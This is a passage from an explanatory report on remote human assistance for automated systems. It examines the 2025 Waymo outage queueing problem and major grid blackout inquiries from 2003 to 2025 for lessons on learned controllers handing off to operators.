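Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence supports this, at least for the delays at dark signals. Each car did what its designers intended, and waiting for a person is sensible when a single car is unsure. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages.

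At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and confirmed that the surge had delayed both its answers to the cars and its hotline. Its managers said they had waited to stop the service so that passengers could reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The utility's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. One manager told the supervisors that Waymo adjusts the number of assistants to demand, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), but on the evening of the outage the adjustment was evidently too slow or too small. The company would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

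### What the regulators did

California's new rules followed in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a 30-second limit for answering emergency services and a two-minute limit for directing cars to leave an emergency zone. The department can also restrict fleet size. The 30-second limit comes from a law passed in 2024, before the outage.

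Companies must now report when a car gets stuck, and whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. But *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (California State Assembly, 2026) defines a stuck car narrowly, as one that someone has to retrieve or drive away, on the spot or remotely. More than 96 per cent of the stops on 20 December would not count, because the cars eventually drove on. To detect the next overload of remote staff, a regulator would also need to know how long cars waited for assistance.

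Those figures are hard to obtain. Seven companies, including Waymo, refused to reveal how often their remote staff help a car, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. If a company only hurries its assistants, their answers may therefore get worse even if the queues get shorter.

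ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. A month later, the state approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. Commission staff found in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the company had answered their questions about passenger safety during disruptions and that its safety plan was complete. The decision does not assess whether Waymo's remote staff could handle another surge.

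### How simultaneous requests create a backlog

These numbers are invented and do not describe Waymo. A fleet has 600 cars, and each sends a request every 100 minutes on average, so the fleet sends 6 requests a minute. Ten assistants each take about a minute per request, so together they can answer about 10 a minute. If the requests arrive independently, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of less than two seconds.

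Then the traffic lights fail, and for one hour each car sends a request every 40 minutes. That makes 15 requests a minute, 5 more than the assistants can answer. The backlog grows by 5 a minute until the lights return, and then shrinks by 4 a minute.

| Minutes after the lights fail | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Seconds |
| 15 | 75 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 15 minutes |
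| 60 (lights return) | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 90 | 180 | 18 minutes |
| 135 | 0 | Seconds |

The one-hour blackout adds 540 requests. If those requests were spread evenly over a whole day, the average wait would still be under three seconds. A staffing plan based on the daily average would therefore seem to provide more than enough people, but it would fail completely during a blackout.

The calculation is too simple because a waiting car does not send new requests. Allowing for this, about 155 cars would be waiting after an hour, and the number would level off near 200, a third of the fleet. On a real street, stationary cars also block others, which then need help.

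Staffing for the surge would take at least 15 assistants in this example, and many more in a larger outage. Avoiding repeated questions is cheaper. If the fleet's cars encountered 30 dark junctions, and one confirmation at each were valid for all of them for 15 minutes, the blackout would add 2 requests a minute instead of 9. That would bring the total to 8 a minute, which ten assistants can handle. One wrong answer would then affect every car at that junction, so someone should check shared answers more carefully and let them expire.

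Waymo has made similar changes. It can now mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also alerts its staff, so they can respond earlier than they did in December.

### Rules for many controllers and few operators

In the competition, one controller had the operator's whole attention budget to itself. If ten regional controllers each had such a budget, a storm could bring 30 alarms to one control room within 15 minutes without any controller exceeding its limit. This suggests that infrastructure controllers that share operators also need to share a budget, and that a program should combine alarms with the same cause into one call.

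The queue should also be ordered by urgency. If two controllers are waiting for an operator and their lines will trip in 8 and 50 minutes, the operator should see the 8-minute problem first, even if the other call came in earlier. Each call should therefore include an estimate of the time left. If that time is shorter than the current wait, the operator will answer too late, so the fallback has to act without an answer.

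Every call also needs a default action in case nobody responds. Waymo's cars stayed stopped at the junction, which was cautious for the passengers but not for the ambulance behind them. Several robotaxi companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. On a grid, the default might be the fallback's best tested action, with a deadline that leaves enough time for it to work. The operator should be able to see that deadline and the other information needed to take over.

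A controller should also regularly confirm that it can still call a human, because silence can mean that the alarm has failed. In Ohio in 2003, a control room's alarm software failed without the operators noticing.

Designers can test this before installation by giving every simulated controller the same fault at the same moment, with only as many operators as will be on duty. They should measure how long the last call waits for an answer and what happens to the equipment in the meantime. A test with one controller and an attentive operator would not have revealed the problem with Waymo's confirmation rule.

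## What blackout inquiries from 2003 to 2011 found about handoffs

No learned controller took part in any of the four blackouts described here, so applying their lessons to one is again an inference. The inquiries are still the best record of people taking over a grid that is already failing, which the competitions could not test because their operator was imaginary. The record is one-sided because nobody investigates the occasions when a dispatcher took over in time to prevent a blackout.

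### Ohio, 14 August 2003: the alarms stopped

The blackout of August 14, 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and a regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to watch for dangers that FirstEnergy missed. Both lost their warning tools that afternoon.

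MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from measurements. It normally ran every five minutes and fed an N-1 check. At about 12:15 it produced a bad result because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the automatic trigger to find the problem, corrected it by about 13:00, forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered at about 14:40 that the trigger was still off, but by then another line, outside its area, had tripped, and the program failed again. An engineer identified that line as the likely cause at 15:09. A MISO operator replied, wrongly, that the line was in service, and MISO didn't phone the neighbouring coordinator to check for another twenty minutes. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

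FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single event. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid measurements, but it had no alert for a failure of the alarm software. When the server failed at 14:41, the system moved its programs, including the stalled alarm software, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

Automatic pages alerted the computer staff to both server failures. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that every process was running. No alarms were reaching the control room, but the staff did not ask anyone there whether alarms were arriving. Meanwhile, the pens on many of the control room's paper charts had been drawing flat lines at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

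| Time | Event | Response in FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | None |
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP phones about a line that tripped and reconnected | The operators have no alarm for it and drop the matter |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line trips at 44% of its rating | None |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again to confirm the earlier trip | An operator sees no alarm and therefore no problem |
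| 15:32 | A second line trips at 88% of its rating | None |
| 15:35–15:41 | A power plant, another control centre and MISO phone about disturbances | The operators suspect a fault on somebody else's system |
| 15:41 | A third line trips at 93% of its emergency rating | None at first |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating: "I think we've got something seriously sick" |
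| 15:45 | AEP phones about the third line | The shift supervisor warns a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth line, Sammis–Star, trips on overload and the cascade begins | The operators have not disconnected any customers |

The first three lines all touched trees that had grown too tall. One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the operator may have written it later, and the investigators found no sign that colleagues heard about the loss.

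The alarm system's silent failure did more harm than a failure the operators knew about would have. If they had known, they could have slowly checked their screens by hand and found most of what they needed. Instead, they doubted the people who phoned to report problems because no alarms had sounded. AEP was also unsure of its own data and attributed the first trip to a "fluke".

The grid remained N-1 secure until the first line tripped at 15:05, and FirstEnergy then had an hour to act before the Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57. The reliability rules allowed 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but the second line tripped after 26. In the investigators' simulations, disconnecting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Just before that line tripped, FirstEnergy would have had to disconnect 1,500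 megawatts. It had no automatic scheme for this and could switch off few customers remotely, so it would have needed part of the hour to send staff to substations.

At 15:35, AEP had asked for a different remedy, a 350-megawatt cut in power trades across the region. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to arrange. The investigators calculated that this one would have done little to relieve the overloaded line anyway, because most of the power on that line was serving local customers.

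Repairing the automation would also have interfered with running the grid. After 15:42 the computer staff and the operators discussed a complete restart but decided against it, because lines were tripping and a restart would have disabled the functions that still worked. A complete restart the next morning did bring the alarms back. Operators of a learned controller that needs a restart in an emergency would face the same choice.

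When the computer staff checked the program at 15:08, they confirmed that it was running but not that alarms were reaching the screen. A useful test of a controller's link to its operators sends a harmless alarm along the whole path at regular intervals and uses separate equipment to warn the operators if it fails to arrive.

### Italy, 28 September 2003: fifteen minutes that nobody had counted

Six weeks later, a Swiss line failed and all of mainland Italy lost power. UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, described the blackout in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004).

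At three in the morning Italy was importing about 6,950 megawatts and using half that amount to pump water into its hydroelectric reservoirs. The line from Mettlen to Lavorgo then arced to a tree and tripped. Its power moved to other lines, and the load on the one from Sils to Soazza rose to about 110 per cent of capacity. UCTE's experts later calculated that this line could bear the overload for about 15 minutes before it sagged too low.

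| Minutes after the first trip | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (03:01:42) | The Mettlen–Lavorgo line trips, and automatic reconnection fails |
| 6 | Operators try to reconnect it by hand and fail |
| 9 | The Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, phones the Italian control centre in Rome and asks for 300 megawatts less import |
| 15 | The Sils–Soazza line reaches its calculated limit |
| 19 | The 300-megawatt reduction is in effect |
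| 24 | The Sils–Soazza line arcs to a tree and trips; 12 seconds later Italy is cut off from the European grid |
| 26 | The Italian grid collapses |

ETRANS's automation was working, and its N-1 check had correctly predicted the overload. The remedy on its checklist was to phone Rome and have the pumps stopped and generation raised. The operators could see the overload but did not know it had a 15-minute limit.

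The Swiss operators spent most of the first ten minutes trying to reconnect the line and arranging measures within Switzerland. An automatic device blocked the reconnection because the alternating voltages at the two ends of the line were 42 degrees out of step, above the device's limit of 30. The heavy flow to Italy caused that difference, so reconnection was unlikely to work until Italy took less power. ETRANS had only one operator on shift to handle both the reconnection and the reduction in Italy.

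The phone call could still have prevented the blackout. The Italian operators had authority to stop the pumps, which would have cut demand by about 3,500 megawatts within roughly five minutes. If ETRANS had requested this at 03:10:47, the pumps would have stopped about a minute before the 15-minute limit. ETRANS instead asked for a reduction of 300 megawatts, the amount by which Italy was exceeding its import schedule. According to UCTE's calculations, that reduction could have been just enough if it had come within the limit, the weather had been as assumed and every tree had been at its proper distance.

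The ETRANS control centre says it reported the tripped line and the resulting overload, but the control centre in Rome remembers only a request to cut imports. Neither gave the investigators a recording. The procedure required a fax to confirm the call, but the first fax in ETRANS's log was sent at 04:34, an hour after the collapse.

SFOE, the Swiss energy office, blamed the Italian operator for responding too slowly. UCTE found that the request was inadequate. The timing fits UCTE's finding better, because the Italian operator delivered what ETRANS had asked for within ten minutes, but the time limit expired six minutes after the call. However, UCTE's members included the companies involved, though its independent experts came from other countries. The Italian and French regulators, AEEG and CRE (2004), had wanted a joint inquiry with SFOE, but withdrew when SFOE insisted that the grid companies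 take part, because they thought the inquiry would then not be independent.

A learned controller that calls an operator and reports ρ = 1.10 would give the operator only what ETRANS already had on its screen. The missing information was how long the line could stay at 1.10.

### Germany, 4 November 2006: an action nobody had calculated

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a double 380-kilovolt line so that a cruise ship could pass down the river Ems. It had planned to do this at 01:00 the next morning, but the shipyard asked for it three hours earlier. According to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, E.ON Netz told neighbouring grid operators about the new time only at 19:00, too late to reduce the power trades planned for that hour. Its dispatchers judged from experience, without an N-1 calculation, that the grid would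 remain secure. They switched off the line's two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39.

UCTE's later simulations show that they were wrong. The loss of either of two other lines would have immediately tripped the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which connected E.ON Netz with its neighbour RWE. The two companies had also set their ends of this line very differently:

| Setting | E.ON Netz's end | RWE's end |
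|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1,000 and 2,000 amperes | 1,795 amperes |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 amperes, for up to an hour | 1,995 amperes |
| Automatic trip | 3,000 amperes | 2,100 amperes |

E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know RWE's settings. RWE had given the company these settings in 2003 and mentioned them again in one of several phone calls at about 21:50, but the dispatchers did not take them into account.

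Between 22:05 and 22:07 the flow rose by 100 megawatts and passed RWE's warning level. RWE phoned at 22:08 and asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz's dispatchers decided to join two busbars at Landesbergen, expecting this to lower the current by 80 amperes. They ran no load-flow calculation. The current rose instead and the line tripped. According to doc.surf's *2006 European blackout*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, the line tripped two seconds after the switching, and the European grid split into three parts 15 seconds later. More than 15 million households lost power.

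Over the next few minutes, the switching was probably worse than doing nothing. The encyclopedia article gives a current of about 1,900 amperes at 22:06, 200 below the trip setting. The flow had grown by about 130 megawatts in eight minutes, or roughly 25 amperes a minute at this voltage. If the current was still near 1,900 and kept rising at that rate, it would have reached the trip setting in about eight minutes, perhaps enough time for a calculation. The current might also have fallen, since UCTE attributes the rise mainly to passing fluctuations in the exchange with the Netherlands.

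Waiting was not safe either. UCTE concluded that a fairly small change in flow could start the cascade, and the loss of one more line would have done so at once. Even if the dispatchers' plan had worked, it would have cut the current by only 80 amperes, to about 1,820, which was still above RWE's warning level. E.ON Netz's opening of the double line half an hour earlier is a clearer example of an unchecked action that did worse than inaction. UCTE found that the grid met the security standards until then, so leaving the line in service would have kept the grid secure.

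A learned controller that simulates each topology action and compares the result with doing nothing would have rejected this one if its grid model was correct, because the simulated current would have risen. It would not have needed RWE's trip setting to do this. With E.ON Netz's own settings, however, the same controller would have calculated that the line was 1,100 amperes from tripping, and might not have acted or called anyone.

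After the split, automatic schemes disconnected customers and pumps in the western part and, together with reserve generation, restored the frequency within about 20 minutes. Automation helped less in the north-east, which had too much generation. Wind farms that had tripped there reconnected automatically while dispatchers were trying to reduce generation. Most grid operators had no live data from generators on the local networks, so dispatchers elsewhere in the region had to make very deep cuts at other power plants.

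E.ON blamed the blackout on "errors of human assessment" and ruled out a technical failure, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006). That account is accurate but incomplete, because UCTE notes that E.ON Netz's control centre, unlike most others, had no automatic N-1 check, so its dispatchers had to rely on experience unless they started a calculation themselves.

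### US Southwest, 8 September 2011: eleven minutes

*September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* (Mirheydar, 2012), a summary for the US energy regulator FERC, describes how a 500-kilovolt line tripped during maintenance work. Its power moved onto lower-voltage networks, where voltages fell and equipment overloaded. Eleven minutes after the disturbance began, 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico were without power. NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, adds in *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* that the whole San Diego area lost power, in some places for 12 hours.

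Several automatic schemes operated in those minutes, and some disconnected customers. One was a remedial action scheme, a preset response that changes generation, lines or load when it detects a particular condition. Another, known as the "Safety Net", separated one part of the grid from the rest. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) lists the failure to study and coordinate such schemes among the causes.

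Protection schemes that each work properly alone can fail together. In an invented example, two lines each carry 600 megawatts into a city, and each can carry 800. A scheme at the first line opens it to protect a nearby transformer. The second line then carries 1,200 megawatts, so its own scheme opens it too, and the city loses its entire supply. An engineer who tests either scheme alone, with the other line in service, finds nothing wrong. A learned controller would be another such automatic device, so its training simulator has to model the schemes around it, including those that belong to neighbouring companies.

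The operators also had a poor view of the grid beyond their own borders. Troutman Energy Report's list of causes includes planning models with outdated information about neighbouring networks, a lack of live data from those networks, and too little attention to equipment below 100 kilovolts. The Electricity Forum's *FERC-NERC blackout report calls for improved planning* attributes the blackout to poor planning and poor awareness of conditions, which had allowed the grid to become insecure before the day's trouble began.

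Eleven minutes is very little time for people to correct that. In the Italian blackout, ETRANS took nine minutes to make the first call to Rome. A learned controller with the same incomplete data might have reacted sooner, but its decisions would have been no better informed.

### The four blackouts compared

| | Ohio 2003 | Italy 2003 | Germany 2006 | US Southwest 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had automation failed, and did the operators know? | Yes; FirstEnergy's operators raised it after 88 minutes | No; the N-1 check had predicted the overload | No; E.ON Netz had no automatic N-1 check | The schemes operated, but nobody had studied them together |
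| How much time was there? | An hour from the first critical trip to the cascade | 24 minutes to the second trip, of which 15 were within the line's limit | 31 minutes after the double line opened, 2 after RWE's urgent call | 11 minutes for the whole disturbance |
| What did the operators believe? | That the trouble was on another company's system | That the overload was not urgent | That the grid was secure, and later that joining the busbars would lower the current | They had not recognised that the grid was insecure |
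| Did action help? | They took none in time; disconnecting customers would probably have worked | It was too small and too late | It made things worse | The automatic schemes did not prevent the collapse |

Automation had broken down only in Ohio. A monitor for crashed software would have detected that failure but missed the other three. In those three, the operators lacked a fact that somebody else had or could have worked out, such as the time limit on the Sils–Soazza line, RWE's trip setting or the state of a neighbour's network.

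In the three earlier cases, AEP phoned FirstEnergy, ETRANS phoned Rome and RWE phoned E.ON Netz, each before the decisive line tripped. A lack of contact was therefore not the main problem there either. This matters when measuring a controller by whether it called for help in time. ETRANS called 17 minutes before the Italian collapse. An alarm that early, naming the right region, would have earned about 50 points out of 100 under the scoring that the 2021 grid competition appears to have used.

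The amount of time available doesn't explain the outcomes either. FirstEnergy's operators had the most time, an hour, but did the least with it because they reported no problem for the first 37 minutes. A designer who promises an operator an hour's warning should measure that hour from when the operator understands the problem.

The claims about what would have prevented each blackout deserve some caution, because they come from simulations that investigators ran afterwards, with data that no dispatcher had and no pressure to decide. The claim about Ohio holds only if somebody would have deliberately cut off 500 to 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron based on a calculation. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, compared the 2003 blackouts and found that each began with something trivial, such as a line touching a tree, and that other problems then made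 it worse. A dispatcher who sees only the trivial part has little reason to take drastic action.

### What the inquiries recommended, and what changed

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's first demand was that governments make the reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. The U.S. Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory rules became enforceable in June 2007. Some repairs came sooner, such as MISO's analysis tools, which were finished and in full operation by the time the inquiry ended in April 2004. Training was a harder problem. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job and had never practised an emergency in a simulator, and their official certification covered little about emergencies.

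NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a separate inquiry, placed responsibility on the people and organisations whose decisions led to the blackout. It argued that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose". The same reasoning applies to a controller that fails in a situation its designers never tested.

After the Italian blackout, UCTE recommended mandatory emergency procedures between neighbouring operators, joint training, more exchange of live data, and a rule on how quickly a grid must return to N-1 security after a failure. Within months, the companies involved had lowered the limit on Italian imports, organised joint training for Swiss and Italian dispatchers, and added the voltage angle to ETRANS's N-1 check. ETRANS also began hiring so that two operators would be on every shift by mid-2004.

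The rest of the continent was slower to adopt the advice. After the 2006 blackout, UCTE found that joint simulator training between neighbours was still uncommon. This time it asked for mandatory, regular N-1 calculations linked to the alarm system, numerical checks of every prepared remedy, and a shared live view of the whole European grid. It also wanted grid operators to have control over generators' output and receive live data from smaller generators. Operators in the western Balkans had automatic N-1 calculations by 2024, but these ran too seldom to warn them in time.

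The joint FERC and NERC inquiry into the 2011 US Southwest blackout made 27 recommendations, according to *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* by WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western grid. The recommendations included better live monitoring, more data from neighbouring grids, studies of equipment below 100 kilovolts and a review of relay settings. In July 2012 the head of NERC wrote to WECC about eight broader concerns. The mandatory rules had been enforceable for about four years when the blackout happened, but investigators still found that operators could not see enough of neighbouring grids, as earlier investigators had found in Ohio.

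## What inquiries into the 2025 blackouts in Spain, Portugal and Chile found

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal went from acceptable voltages to a complete blackout in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. The fastest of the blackouts from 2003 to 2011 took eleven minutes. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, describes the 2025 blackout as Europe's first caused by voltages that were too high. People and conventional automation ran both this grid and Chile's, so the conclusions below about learned controllers are again inferences.

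### Why voltage rises on a lightly loaded grid

In an alternating-current grid, some power only moves back and forth between the equipment's electric and magnetic fields and does no work for customers. Engineers call it reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). It largely determines the voltage, which rises where equipment produces more reactive power than other equipment nearby absorbs and falls where it produces less.

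A power line produces reactive power whenever it is switched on, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current falls by 30 per cent, the absorption falls by about half, while the production hardly changes. A lightly loaded line is therefore a net source of reactive power. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* points out that this is to be expected on sunny days, when solar panels supply customers locally and less power has to cross the high-voltage grid.

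Operators can lower the voltage by having generators absorb more reactive power, connecting shunt reactors (large coils that absorb it), or switching lines off. Spain used all three methods.

### Damping the oscillations raised the voltage

The grid was already hard to control that morning. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the voltage at one stage changed by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes, and protection equipment disconnected some large customers. EPRI is an American research institute, and the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for its review.

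Two oscillations followed, in which power flows and voltages rose and fell rhythmically. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 swings a second, and came from a power converter in southern Spain. Bialek (2026) attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, the Iberian grid swung against the eastern European grid about once every five seconds.

The Spanish and French control rooms followed an agreed procedure. They reduced exports from Spain, changed the control mode of the direct-current link to France and reconnected lines, including ten at 400 kilovolts by Bialek's count. The Spanish operators also disconnected shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

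All of this except the change to the link tends to raise the voltage. The reconnected lines produced reactive power. The lower exports reduced the current on other lines, so those lines absorbed less reactive power. Operators cut the exports by reducing wind and solar output, and those plants also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

ENTSO-E's experts judged that the measures had damped the oscillations and that the resulting voltages were still within the permitted range. EPRI was more critical, estimating that the grid's own damping was close to zero during the oscillations and noting that new ones kept appearing through the morning. It would have preferred operators to start hydroelectric generators with stabilisers, which damp oscillations and can also absorb reactive power. EPRI found no explanation in the public reports it reviewed for why they did not. It also warned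 that a procedure designed for natural oscillations may not work on one forced by a single faulty plant, which has to be found and disconnected.

A learned controller of the kind tested in the grid competitions would probably have missed the danger, because its activation threshold depends on line loading, and low line loading was part of the problem. Many of those controllers also have a hand-written rule to reconnect any line that is out of service. In Spain, operators had left lines out of service to hold the voltage down, so reconnecting them would have raised it. The benchmarks would not have revealed this, because the simulator controls voltage automatically.

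### From rising voltage to collapse in 79 seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages were below 420 kilovolts, the usual upper limit in Europe for a 400-kilovolt grid. The times below come from ENTSO-E's briefing on its final report and from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's detailed summary of that report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points; over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
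| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage and takes 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts trip in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberian generators begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the collapse is complete |

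The order of events within a given second is less certain than it appears in the table. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the experts' warning that some clocks were not synchronised accurately enough and that the list of trips may be incomplete.

The first 500 megawatts did more harm than their size suggests, because these plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that their reactive power was always the same fraction of their output. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the relation as

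ΔQ = ΔP × tan(arccos(pf))

where ΔP is the change in output, ΔQ the change in reactive power and pf the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 0.203, so a reduction of 500 megawatts removes about 100 Mvar of absorption. With the voltage rising, the grid needed these plants to absorb more, and the rule they followed made them absorb less.

The Granada trip then removed 165 Mvar of absorption at once. That raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose protection disconnected them too, and each disconnection removed more absorption. Overvoltage also disconnected small solar installations, most of which the grid operators could neither see nor control.

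The voltage on the 400-kilovolt side at Granada was 417.9 kilovolts just before the trip, within even the stricter European limit. According to EPRI, the voltage had risen too fast for the transformer to adjust, so it was too high on the 220-kilovolt side, where plants connect. An operator or program monitoring only the main grid would have read an acceptable value until the first plants tripped.

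### What was automatic and what needed a person

Spain's means of controlling voltage differed widely in speed:

| Equipment | Who or what operated it | In the last minute |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, coal, hydroelectric and nuclear generators | Automatic regulators, with targets from the grid operator; nuclear staff adjusted by hand to meet the grid-side target | Fast, but few were running and some absorbed less than required |
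| Most wind and solar plants | A fixed power factor | No response to voltage |
| Shunt reactors | Operators, by hand | Too slow |
| Lines kept out of service | Operators, by hand | Too slow |
| Transformer tap changers | Some automatic, some by hand | Usually wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step |
| One STATCOM and the converters of the link to France | Automatic, with settings from operators | Fast, but too few |

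A STATCOM is an electronic device that absorbs or produces reactive power almost instantly. According to Maio, Spain's only STATCOM has a capacity of 150 Mvar, which is less than the absorption lost at Granada.

Operators had connected about 58 per cent of the shunt reactor capacity by 12:32, which had helped to stabilise the voltage until then. The rest was available, but ENTSO-E concluded that they could not connect it in time because of the processing that manual switching requires. By EPRI's count, the control room disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected 5 lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link in one ten-minute period that morning. That is one action every 25 seconds, when everybody was already working on the problem. At that pace, operators could have completed three actions between the first rise in voltage and the loss of synchronism, but would not have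 had time to complete one after the Granada trip.

Voltage rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds at some points. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. At half a kilovolt per second, a margin of 5 kilovolts lasts ten seconds. An operating limit of 420 kilovolts would have left 30 to 40 seconds, enough for automatic switching but hardly enough for a person to respond.

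More than a hundred manual switching actions that morning also made the grid harder to understand. N-1 checks and similar programs typically run every five to fifteen minutes, EPRI notes, so their latest results are out of date after a burst of switching. Nobody has published which of these tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

The rules also set the wrong time scale for measuring performance. A Spanish generator counted as controlling voltage properly if it met its target in 75 per cent of five-minute samples each hour, so it could miss three of twelve. The whole cascade took less time than the gap between two samples. The official scale for grid incidents did not register the overvoltage or the earlier oscillations. An overvoltage must last more than 30 seconds to count, and the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for only 16 seconds, according to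 the chapter of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026).

A learned controller that made a decision every five minutes would have had only about a one in four chance of making one during those 79 seconds. Earlier, in the ten minutes after the second oscillation, a controller that accounted for voltage might have helped by recommending that the reactors be reconnected sooner. From 12:32 onwards, only equipment that reacts automatically within seconds could have helped. ENTSO-E's experts likewise considered manual voltage control too slow for the last 38 seconds.

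### Why disconnecting customers did not help

When the frequency fell, automatic schemes in Spain and Portugal disconnected pumps and then customers, as designed, but this did not stop the collapse.

These schemes are designed for a grid that has lost generation, where disconnecting customers should restore the balance between supply and demand. In this case generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high. Disconnecting customers reduces the current on the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage further. It can also switch off any solar panels on the same local circuit, which removes generation that the grid needs. The cascade was well under way by the time the frequency was low enough to trigger the schemes.

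According to the experts' simulations, more inertia, from heavier rotating machines that slow a fall in frequency, would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of the European grid. In other simulations, larger reserves of reactive power, which is used to control voltage, could have prevented the cascade. A fallback has to act on the quantity that is out of control, but Iberia's acted on frequency when the problem was voltage.

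Albustami and Taha propose a program to detect such a danger earlier. For each possible next event, such as a plant trip or a reconnected line, it predicts the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the seconds in which the relay might operate. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid, the program flagged every event that caused a second trip within that time. It could check commands from an operator or a learned controller. But it requires the relays' settings, or at least limits on them, and in Spain many settings did not match the rules.

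### Who was responsible

ENTSO-E's experts were not asked to assign liability and found no single cause. The parties involved have been less reserved.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed one group of plants for disconnecting when they should not have and another for failing to control voltage as the rules required. It had planned the day assuming that all of them would comply. After the European report came out, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it "did not fail" and that the experts had found no breach on its part.

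Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that the Spanish government's committee blamed errors at conventional power plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator. The committee concluded that too few plants able to control voltage were running that day, although Spain had enough of them. Strategic Energy quotes the minister, Sara Aagesen, as saying that plants disconnected "without technical justification" before the voltage reached the legal threshold.

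The EPRI review gives the technical side of the generating companies' case. One of two generators that Red Eléctrica had chosen to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable the night before the blackout, and the operator did not replace it. The number of large generators available for voltage control was then the lowest of the year. In recordings that Endesa supplied, the grid's operators discuss this shortage and mention the market's order of dispatch as an obstacle to fixing it. EPRI says it assigns no blame, but its sponsors own plants that others have faulted, and it worked from the preliminary report of October 2025.

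Associations of wind and solar plant owners argued, in a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), that the law did not allow these plants to take part in voltage control at the time. EPRI agrees that the rules required the plants to run at a fixed power factor, and adds that almost every other grid with a lot of renewable power gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago.

The European findings support part of each account. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than required, and some plants disconnected too early. But the experts also list the manually operated reactors among the main causes, and Red Eléctrica's summary of the root causes omits them. According to pv magazine, the experts also found that the control room had no live view of the gap between the reactive power that generators should have supplied and the amount they supplied. Red Eléctrica may have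 run a system that reacted too slowly without breaking any rule.

Nobody can establish whether several of the early plant trips were justified, because the plants' owners told the investigators they had no fault recordings. A learned controller's actions could be similarly hard to judge afterwards unless it logs its inputs and commands with timestamps from a synchronised clock.

### What the experts want to automate

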